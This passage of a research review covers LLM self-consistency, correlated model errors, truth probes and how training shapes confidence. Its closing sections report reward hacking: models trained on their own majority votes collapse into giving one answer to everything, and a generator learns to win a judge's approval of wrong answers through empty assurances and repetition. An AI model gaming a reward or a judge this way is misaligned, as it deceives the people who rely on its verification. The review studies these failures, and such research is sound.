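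Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the same data to study why wrong samples agree. They used some of the students' runs to estimate how often the model gives each answer to a question, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced between 81% and 93% of the agreement in wrong runs on the science questions, and between 59% and 78% in mathematics. In five newer open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. The model's tendency to give a particular wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most wrong agreement. Repeating the question measures that tendency more precisely but doesn't provide evidence that the answer is wrong.

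Agreement still helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues found that it did so with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85, depending on the model and benchmark. It can also save computation. In Ding's data, sampling only until a consensus formed required 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy. Stopping early only requires knowing that further samples won't change the vote.

Ding did not include models trained to reason, so the main results may not carry over to them. A smaller test of three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 science questions, gave mixed results. When at least 80% of the samples agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% of the time for the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

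### Agreement among different models

Different models tend to fail on the same questions and often choose the same wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of Ding's science questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Based on how often each model picks each letter, we would expect about five matches. In the study of Fermi estimates, two models' average errors on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or between 0.6 and 0.7 with methods less sensitive to extreme values.

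Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such correlations do to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

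effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with a correlation of 0.391 can't raise the panel's effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as its best single member (71.8%). Independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%.

Unanimous verdicts were still right more often than the average judge, 90.9% of the time compared with about 68%. But if the judges had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the shared errors may not be errors in the usual sense. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the models may consistently read these differently from a narrow majority of people.

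The pattern is similar for questions with more clear-cut answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper's conclusion that the group therefore "knows" the answer is too generous, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

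The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after allowing for shared features. Similar training text could cause this, and so could mistakes in the answer key, because good models will agree with one another where the key is wrong.

### Checks that can fail separately

Jin and colleagues also had their medical models check answers using a different question from the original one. When a model's second attempt disagreed with an answer it had accepted, the model stated the smallest visible difference between the two answers. It then examined the image for that feature alone, in a new conversation that mentioned neither answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict.

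This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones, so the check was selective, though it left most of the errors in place. Replacing the image with a similar one had not been selective, since the models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones.

*Solver Agent* (2026) builds the same idea into a system for theoretical physics. A separate checker receives only the step in question and the results it depends on, and is instructed to derive the step another way or test it on special cases. A physical formula often has several derivations and a simple case with a known result, while an isolated fact such as a composer's birthplace has neither.

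## What probes trained on correctness read

A model that has learned a false birthplace for someone will probably judge that birthplace correct when asked. But the model's activations might still contain information that isn't reflected in its judgment, in which case a linear probe could flag errors that the model approves.

Activations may carry information about truth because false claims tend to appear in the same texts. A model that represents a web page as wrong about vaccines can better predict what the page will say about fluoride. But a probe learns whatever predicts its labels. Models judge most of their right answers to be correct and some of their wrong ones to be incorrect, so a probe can separate right from wrong answers fairly well by detecting the judgment the model is about to give. Such a probe would miss the same errors as the model.

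### Early truth probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to label statements such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" true or false, using the activations they produced in OPT-6.7b, a language model from Meta. The network did fairly well on subjects left out of its training. The same year, Marks and Tegmark reported that a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of activations, could also do this, and that a probe trained on one set of statements still worked on another. The weights of such a probe define a truth direction, along which true statements score high and false ones score low.

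Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA 30b, another Meta model. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a subject left out of training, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". This is worse than chance, but a probe that simply ignored the word "not" would have been right only about 18% of the time, so these probes were doing something more complicated. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

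The choice of layer may explain part of the trouble. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a separate linear probe at every layer of four small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones. These layers seem to encode the association between Paris and France before the "not" has any effect. In the middle layers, the probes began to work well on negated statements too.

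Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. They also used an older model, more varied statements and more flexible probes, any of which could matter.

### Right answers that the model rejects

These experiments used statements that researchers wrote, mostly about facts the models presumably knew, so they couldn't show what a probe does when the truth and the model's judgment differ. Lu tested this in July 2026 with answers that four models of up to 14 billion parameters produced themselves. Some of the answers were to mathematics problems, and others named the actor who played a film character.

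Lu recorded the activations at the last token of each answer. In a separate step, Lu showed the model its answer again and asked whether it believed the answer was correct, taking the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its verdict. In Lu's illustration, a model incorrectly answers 197 to 14 × 14 and then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86.

This sorts the answers into four groups. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, Lu's sample contained:

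| | Model approves | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 2,139 | 168 |
| Wrong answers | 1,719 | 588 |

Lu averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the averages from one another to get three directions:

mixed direction = right approved − wrong rejected

verdict direction = ½ × [(right approved − right rejected) + (wrong approved − wrong rejected)]

correctness direction = ½ × [(right approved − wrong approved) + (right rejected − wrong rejected)]

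Researchers can find the verdict direction by comparing equally correct answers that got different verdicts, and the correctness direction by comparing answers that got the same verdict but differ in correctness. If they have only examples on which the verdict agrees with the truth, they will find the mixed direction, which is the sum of the two, and can't tell from it whether a probe's result depends on the verdict or on correctness.

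The test uses only the conflict cases, which are the right answers the model rejected and the wrong answers it approved. Suppose we take one of each at random. If a direction gives the approved wrong answer the higher score, it agrees with the verdict and gets correctness backwards. If it gives the rejected right answer the higher score, the reverse holds. On these cases, therefore,

AUROC for correctness = 1 − AUROC for the verdict

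Any direction that follows the verdict must score below 0.5 on correctness here, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that the model encodes the truth in reverse.

Lu fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on the other, averaging over layers from 40% to 80% of the way through each model. The last column below follows from the equation:

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Verdict direction, AUROC for verdict | Correctness direction, AUROC for correctness | Correctness direction, AUROC for verdict |
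|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.778 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.566 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.785 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
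| OLMo-3-7B | films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.559 |

The verdict direction transferred in all eight tests. The correctness direction scored below chance in all eight, although the 95% confidence interval for OLMo's mathematics test just includes 0.5. In the six tests on the Qwen and Llama models, the correctness direction predicted the verdict about as well as the verdict direction did, and their AUROCs differed by no more than 0.05.

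This is odd, because the correctness direction only compares answers that got the same verdict. A possible reason is that Lu counted any probability of "Yes" from 0.7 upwards as approval, so answers with the same verdict could still differ in how strongly the model approved them. If the approved right answers tended to get 0.99 and the approved wrong ones 0.80, subtracting one group from the other would leave that difference in, and the correctness direction would partly be a verdict direction.

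A more common method subtracts the average for all wrong answers from the average for all right ones, regardless of verdict. Lu also tried this, and the resulting direction ranked approved wrong answers above rejected right ones in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

### How much correctness is left

The conflict cases show which of two influences is stronger, but the weaker one may still be there. Lu also fitted a regression to all four groups, comparing answers to the same question. For Llama's correctness direction, fitted on mathematics and tested on films, the coefficients imply these average scores, in units of roughly one standard deviation:

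| | Model approves | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0.68 | −0.26 |
| Wrong answers | 0.43 | −0.85 |

Among answers with the same verdict, the right ones score higher. But the verdict affects the score more than correctness does, so approved wrong answers score above rejected right ones. The coefficients give the same order in all eight tests, though in one the approved right and approved wrong answers are almost level.

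The activations therefore carry some information about correctness that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out. It is unclear how much of this information goes beyond the model's own opinion. If a model approves right answers slightly more firmly than wrong ones, a probe that detects only the firmness of approval will also weakly predict correctness. A developer could still use the probe to rank answers, but P(True) might give the same ranking without one.

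The best sign of a separate signal came from Llama on mathematics. When Lu fitted the directions on some mathematics problems and tested them on others, Llama's correctness direction scored 0.693 for correctness on the conflict cases, and its verdict direction scored 0.652 for the verdict. Two directions that both followed the verdict could not both have scored above 0.5, so Llama's activations indicated which answers were right where the verdict was wrong. But the same correctness direction scored only 0.222 on film questions. In the other seven combinations of model and subject, the correctness direction scored below 0.5 even when it was fitted and tested on the same subject.

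Lu checked several other explanations. The gap between the two directions remained after controlling for the probability and length of the answers. Both directions also behaved in much the same way on two multiple-choice benchmarks not used to fit them. To test whether the verdict direction only predicted a habit of saying "yes", Lu replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y on those benchmarks and swapped their meanings. The verdict direction still did better in all 16 comparisons, although four of the differences were too uncertain to be strong evidence.

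### What the conflict cases allow one to infer

Lu's 70% threshold favours the verdict, because it removed the cases where the model's own judgment was weak and another signal might have shown more clearly. With a 50% threshold, the verdict direction still did better in 228 of 280 combinations of layer and test, down from 252 at 70%.

Any test of this kind has a deeper limit, because conflict cases are by definition the ones where the model's judgment was wrong. Suppose the activations contain all the evidence a model has about its answers, and its verdicts summarise that evidence perfectly and are right 95% of the time. A probe that read the evidence perfectly would then get every conflict case wrong, even though it would be right about 95% of answers overall.

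So the low scores are evidence against a linear truth signal that is separate from the verdict, stronger than it, and shared between mathematics and films, but they don't show that probes do badly in ordinary use. Lu tested only directions made from averages, so a more flexible probe might find more. Lu also did not alter the activations, so the study doesn't show whether the models use the verdict direction when they produce their verdicts.

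### Knowledge recall as a proxy

On factual questions, much of what probes detect may be whether the model recalled anything about the subject. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that the same recall process can produce both facts and falsehoods. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The paper makes the same kind of error when it gives "Obama studied in Chicago" as a correct completion, because he taught law there but studied elsewhere.

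A language model usually recalls a fact in three steps. Early layers gather what the model associates with the subject, attention in the middle layers carries this to the last token, and the upper layers pick out the answer. Cheang and colleagues gave two small open models 12,293 unfinished sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities shifted. They called the error associated if the shift was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. An example of an unassociated error is a guess at the birthplace of someone the model has no information about.

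They then trained detectors to separate right answers from each kind of error. For LLaMA-3-8B, the AUROCs were:

| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

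Page-view counts detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the activations did, even though page views contain no information about what the model wrote. A high score on such errors is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth, because it may only be detecting that the subject is obscure.

An ordinary test would largely miss this weakness, because 84% of LLaMA's errors were unassociated. A single probe that did as well on each kind of error as the separate probes would have an overall AUROC of about 0.89. In use, the share of associated errors depends on what people ask. These errors made up 1% of answers about the least-viewed subjects and 14% of answers about the most-viewed ones.

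Training a model to decline questions had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, and it then declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined only 28% of the questions that led to associated errors, slightly less than the 29.5% it declined of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

Some of the overlap between associated errors and right answers comes from the definition, which picks out errors that depend on the subject's name at least as much as right answers do. Cheang and colleagues accept this for the attention results, but point out that disturbing the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, a test that played no part in the definition, also affected associated errors and right answers alike. Even so, 0.69 is well above chance, so the activations at the last token carry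 some information about truth beyond recall. The paper's claim that they "mainly" reflect recall is more accurate than a claim that they reflect only recall.

Recall could also explain some of the confident wrong verdicts on film questions in Lu's experiment. A model that strongly associates an actor with a film may name that actor for the wrong role and also approve the answer. But Cheang and colleagues did not ask their models for verdicts, so this link between the two experiments is a guess.

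### Statements that take several steps to check

A model can judge "Paris is in France" by recalling one fact, but it must calculate to judge (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. Poulis and colleagues varied the number of steps needed to judge a statement while keeping the subject matter the same. Their simplest statements placed one city in a country. A harder one was, for example, that exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. The arithmetic statements used one, two or three operations.

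At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted on single cities also worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts, but it failed on counts over five cities. Even a probe fitted on counts over two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city counts. A probe fitted on the five-city statements themselves reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the truth of those statements, but along a different direction. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't really count when there are only two cities, because it can check two facts separately. The transfer seems to fail because counting over five cities requires a running total.

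Performance fell similarly on arithmetic. Probes fitted on problems with one operation did much worse on two operations and worse still on three. A probe fitted on two operations still scored below 0.65 on three.

The probes' decline on harder statements may depend more on what a model can compute before it writes anything than on truth. If Llama can't work out a three-step sum while processing it, the activations contain no result for a probe to find. A self-check with written working might do better, but Poulis and colleagues did not test one or compare the probes with the models' own verdicts. The harder statements were also longer, so length may have contributed to the decline.

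The truth direction also depended on the instructions. For simple facts, the direction found when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct was almost at right angles to the one found for the bare statement. Asking also made some probes transfer better. A probe fitted on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to simple facts when the model just processed the statements, but reached 0.96 when the prompt asked for an evaluation. Part of what a truth probe measures seems to arise when the model has to judge, so a probe fitted on statements a model merely processes may be a poor guide to how it checks its own answers.

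### The evidence for a truth signal

Surface wording can't explain all the success of truth probes. In October 2026, Garg published a comparison of Marks and Tegmark's probes with simple counts of letters and words. The probes still worked when the subject changed, but the counts were no help. In a test involving negation, word counts fitted on plain and negated statements about cities were 50% accurate on negated statements about translations, while the probes were 96% to 99% accurate.

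Garg also applied the comparison to other well-known probes, including some that predict a user's age, gender, education and social class from a model's activations. Those probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but predictions from the words of the conversation alone were 92% to 98% accurate. The comparison isn't lenient, so the success of truth probes across subjects is a real result, at least on short factual statements.

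However, a wording baseline doesn't rule out the proxy that Lu tested, the model's own judgment. That judgment is nearly always right on simple statements about cities and translations, and Lu's verdict direction also carried over between subjects.

Human labels cause a related problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, note that researchers label statements by what people know, while a probe is supposed to reveal what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has learned nothing that would make it true or false. A probe with only two labels will still classify it as one or the other. In tests on 16 open models, they added statements about invented places, drugs and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and found a signal for "neither"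 distinct from both truth and falsehood. They also found that truth and falsehood were not simply opposite ends of one direction, and that in some settings common probes did worse than asking the model.

For self-evaluation, the distinction is between an answer that contradicts what the model has learned and one the model has no information about. The unassociated errors that Cheang and colleagues describe seem to be the second kind.

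*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) provides the strongest support for something like belief. It tests the four conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, with linear probes fitted on the activations passed between layers and on single attention heads, which move information between tokens. In large models, the probes were highly accurate. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects, and the results for single heads were especially encouraging.

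The result on uniformity seems to conflict with Herrmann and Levinstein's weak evidence against uniformity, and with the failures Poulis and colleagues found. The variety of the training data may explain much of the difference. A probe trained only on plain statements about cities can rely on many cues that fail elsewhere, and each new kind of statement removes some of them. But variety can't remove a cue that tracks the truth throughout the training data. The model's own judgment is such a cue if the model judges nearly every training statement correctly, however many subjects the data covers.

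A representation of belief also doesn't have to be a separate signal of truth, because a model's beliefs can be mistaken. If Mendozza and Søgaard's directions represent beliefs, they should rank a wrong answer the model believes above a right answer it disbelieves. The directions in Lu's experiment usually ranked answers this way. Lu's results don't establish that those directions represent beliefs, since a readiness to endorse the answer could produce the same ranking, but we would expect such results if a probe trained on correctness mostly found the model's opinion. Such a direction could meet all four conditions to a high degree and still give 197 a high score whenever the model took 14 × 4 to be 57.

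## How training shapes the verdict

The probes in those experiments mostly detected the model's own evaluation of its answer. That evaluation comes from training, which has several stages that each score the model on something different.

### Predicting human text

In the first stage, the model's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the writer wrote. Suppose that people who discuss a certain misconception call it true 70% of the time. If the model gives "true" a probability of p, its average loss is

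loss = −0.7 × ln p − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

If 70% of the writers in the training data who discuss a false claim call it true, the training loss is smallest when the model gives the claim a 0.7 probability of being true. The model therefore learns how often people call the claim true, even though it is false. On subjects where writers are usually right, such as capital cities, the same loss makes the model's probabilities match correctness.

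Base models, which have had only this training, can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary facts. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put about 22,000 factual questions to five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and measured confidence as the average probability per token. Calibration errors ranged from 0.017 to 0.097. When the average probability was at least 0.95, the answer was right 96% to 97% of the time. These figures describe the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, not their verdicts on those answers. The base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested gave calibrated verdicts only when the prompt included examples.

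### Pleasing human raters

Many developers train on human preferences with a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each training example pairs a response that a rater preferred with one the rater rejected, and the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × m)

Here m is the increase in the preferred response's log-probability during training minus the increase in the rejected response's, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Increasing m always lowers the loss, however large m already is. The formula also doesn't depend on which response is correct. If a rater prefers a tidy response with the wrong answer, 197, to a clumsy one with the right answer, 196, the training favours 197.

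Huang and colleagues compared base models with versions that developers had trained further on example responses and preferences. The number of wrong answers with an average probability of at least 0.95 rose from 38–104 per model to 560–2,061. Right answers with probabilities that high also became more common, but proportionally less so. The share of these high-probability answers that were right fell from 96–97% to 74–89%, so the 0.95 threshold was fairly safe for the base models but not for the further-trained versions.

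Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their figures suggest that the chat format matters at least as much. When they gave three of the trained models the same bare prompts as the base models, 49%, 66% and 85% of the extra errors disappeared. What remained was still 4 to 14 times the base models' count. These ratios are rough, because the counts for the same base model differ between the two comparisons (50 and 92 for Qwen3-8B).

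Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of preference training. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO for several passes through the data, once in the standard way and once with a cap on the gap m that depended on the model's uncertainty. The cap removed up to 35.3% of the errors the model made with near certainty and left scores on general reasoning tests about the same. Letting the gap grow without limit seems to cause some of the overconfidence, but well over half of these errors remained with the cap in place.

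Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that preference training can also lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user's beliefs.

### Passing an automatic check

When a program rewards right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, the reward depends on correctness, but it still gives the model no reason to express doubt. Suppose the evidence leaves a 60% chance that answer A is right and a 40% chance that B is. If the model gives A with probability p and B otherwise, then

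expected reward = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The reward is highest when the model gives A with probability p = 1, whereas the loss in the first stage would have been lowest at p = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model to give A every time, so the probability of its answer no longer reflects the 40% chance of B. Saying "I don't know" earns no reward. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks also score it zero, the same as a wrong answer, which favours guessing.

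*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems. Before training on automatic checks, the models had calibration errors above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence. The training made them more confident and more overconfident. Their probabilities still contain some information about correctness, though. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), the confidence of models trained by reinforcement learning became informative only after they had committed to one line of reasoning. Choosing among answers using only the confidence from the informative parts raised accuracy by 6.1 points over majority voting.

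Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three kinds of training on the same data. They trained Qwen3-4B for 1,600 steps by imitation of good examples, by DPO, or by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes the higher-scoring answers to a question more likely. The data included questions that asked the model whether its own answer was correct. They took the probability of "Yes" as a share of "Yes" and "No" together, which gave these results on the three tasks that used self-evaluation:

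| Further training | AUROC, school maths | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, trivia with documents | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.773 | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.161 |
| Imitation | 0.897 | 0.908 | 0.924 | 0.049 |
| GRPO | 0.799 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.131 |
| DPO | 0.629 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.114 |

Imitation uses the same logarithmic loss as the first stage of training, which matched the model's probabilities to what people write. Because the labels now come from an answer key, the loss matches the probability of "Yes" to the share of answers that are right.

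The abstract of *Know When You're Wrong* reports that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. DPO did considerably lower AUROC on school mathematics, but GRPO slightly improved every figure in the table. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows only the effect of further reinforcement learning.

Imitation also made the model's confidence scores more useful. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Before the extra training, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly every score was close to 0 or 1. After the training, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

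Training a model to imitate examples doesn't always improve its confidence measures. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked twelve such measures in six models and found that their quality varied widely before and after this training. One quality score fell by as much as 0.290 between consecutive passes through the data.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A developer can also reward the stated confidence itself. If a model states a confidence of c in an answer whose chance of being right is q, its average Brier penalty is

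penalty = q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²

The model minimizes its penalty by stating the real chance (c = q), but q depends on which cues the model uses. A model that sorted questions by difficulty and stated its success rate at each level would be perfectly calibrated without looking at its answers. Better cues would lower the penalty further, but they only need to work on the training questions, so a proxy that never failed there would get the same penalty as a real check.

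*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's AI safety fellowship programme, used the Brier score as the reward for training a model to forecast events. The model became better calibrated and better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Training by imitation improved the model's ability to distinguish them by less and made its calibration worse, whereas imitation improved calibration in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

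The effect of such a reward depends on the confidence levels the model already uses. If a model states at least 90% confidence for every answer, it never gives a wrong one 30%, so training has no low confidence to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first training the model to imitate examples that cover the whole range of confidence. When an example's answer is wrong, the model learns to imitate only the low confidence, not the solution. Starting the reward training from this model improved both calibration and discrimination under all five reward methods tested, without reducing accuracy.

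*CALIBER* (2026) rewards two confidence levels, one that the model states before reasoning and one that it states after. The first can only be an estimate of the question's difficulty, while the second can also draw on the solution. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the method's calibration error was among the lowest of those compared.

### Training the verdict itself

A more direct approach is to reward a model for judging its own answers correctly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models this way. At each training step, a model solved mathematics problems, and a program marked the solutions against an answer key. The model then judged its own solutions and received a reward for each verdict that matched the key, but none for solving the problems.

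Chen and colleagues balanced every batch so that half of the solutions were right and half were wrong. Otherwise, a model whose solutions are nearly always right could get more reward by approving everything than by using a fairly good check. In a balanced batch, approving everything is right only half the time. But in use, when nearly all answers are right, most of the check's rejections can be mistaken.

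To find out whether the skill applied to other models' answers, Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. For comparison, they also tested models that they had trained only to solve problems. These are the percentages of verdicts that were right:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
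| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The checking skill carried over to another model's work. For the largest model, training to solve problems was almost as good as training to check them, so the claim that learning to solve doesn't improve checking fits the two smaller models better. Verdict accuracy also depends on both sensitivity and bias, so part of the 1.5B model's gain could come from a more suitable threshold for saying "yes".

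Majority voting provides better evidence that sensitivity improved. Chen and colleagues combined the majority vote among the 1.5B model's answers with the model's verdicts on them. Before the model was trained on verdicts, this left accuracy about the same or lowered it by up to 3.6 points. After the training, it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three of four benchmarks and left the fourth unchanged. The verdicts now added information that the vote didn't contain. The 3.4-point gain probably comes from a single problem, though, because that benchmark has only 30.

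Learning to judge also helped the models solve problems. Their average accuracy on six benchmarks was 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the models trained to solve. The 7B model reached its score with about a quarter as many tokens as the 7B model trained to solve. The gain may be smaller than these comparisons suggest, because neither kind of training improved the smallest model much. With majority voting, it solved 52.2% of MATH500 problems before training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to judge.

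In another test, Chen and colleagues gave the 7B model unfinished solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. The version trained to judge reached the right answer much more often than the version trained to solve. Learning to judge finished solutions had apparently also helped the model recover from mistakes partway through a solution.

It isn't clear that this skill would extend to a subject without a checker. The method needs an answer key to mark the verdicts, so the model would have to be trained in mathematics and the skill would have to transfer. Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics and leave other domains open. Their test with DeepSeek's solutions used answers from a different model, but these were also in mathematics. Habits such as redoing a step could plausibly transfer to physics or programming, but they would be little help in checking isolated facts.

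### Rewarding the majority answer

Without an answer key, a developer can use the model's own judgement as the reward, which also puts that judgement to the test.

The simplest version samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but as a reward it strengthens whichever answer was already in front. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive this from the usual training objective, which adds up the reward and subtracts a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. The best response to that objective multiplies the probability of every rewarded answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the most common answer has probability p, its new probability is

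new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This has a simpler form in terms of odds, p / (1 − p), because each update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β). Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with the rest scattered. If each update doubles the odds of the leader, the probabilities change like this:

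| | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| After 1 update | 62.1% | 24.1% | 13.8% |
| After 2 updates | 76.6% | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| After 3 updates | 86.7% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| After 10 updates | 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.04% |

Real updates move in the same direction, but only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that if the same answer remains the most likely and every update raises its probability, that probability approaches 1.

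The proof requires enough samples to keep the same answer in the lead. With eight samples in this example, the wrong answer would lead about 55% of the time and the right one about 30%, with ties otherwise. A lucky run early on could therefore put the right answer in the lead permanently. He et al. saw something similar when they trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with its own certainty as the reward. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. It changed a wrong answer to a right one twice and a right answer to a wrong one once.

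This kind of training can raise accuracy a lot without teaching the model anything. Suppose that on 60% of problems, the model gives the right answer 45% of the time and its most common wrong answer 35% of the time, and that on the rest these rates are reversed. The model is right 41% of the time at first. Once it always gives its most common answer, it is right 60% of the time, the same as a majority vote over its answers without training.

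Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that accuracy can then fall far below that level. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics with 32 samples per problem. At first, accuracy on separate tests rose about as fast as it did when training with an answer key. On the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the reward jumped.

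After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text and then gave the same final answer to almost every problem. The formula for a single question doesn't predict this, but the reward allows it, because a model that answers "7" to everything always agrees with itself and gets the full reward on every problem. The model uses the same weights for all questions, so a habit rewarded on some of them can spread to the rest.

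Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stopping early worked well, and known answers to 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop.
- Taking the majority answers from the original model and keeping them fixed made training stable, with about the same peak accuracy. The wrong majorities still earned a reward, but "7" now paid only where the stored answer was 7.
- Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for three passes through the data. It worked even when they chose the problems by how well the model's answers agreed, without using an answer key.

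Because a model uses the same weights for every problem, training on wrong labels can also improve its accuracy on other problems. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems, using its own majority answers as labels. Almost all of those labels were wrong, yet the model's accuracy on two separate competition benchmarks rose. The training presumably made it commit more firmly to its leading answers in general, and many of those were right on other problems. An early rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the self-generated labels were correct.

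### Rewarding the model's own "yes"

A reward for agreement reinforces agreement whether or not the answers are correct, so the collapse of training under it mainly shows how soon a model learns to exploit the reward. Rentschler and Roberts learned more about a model's verdicts, because they rewarded the model for answers that it judged correct. The generator learned to get a "yes" for wrong answers by adding empty assurances and by repeating the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content.

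The judge didn't have to get worse for this to happen. In shorter runs, it made little difference whether the judge was updated along with the generator or kept fixed. When two other models served as fixed judges, accuracy rose and then began to fall. The verdicts were accurate on the generator's early solutions, but training moved the generator towards solutions that were judged inaccurately.

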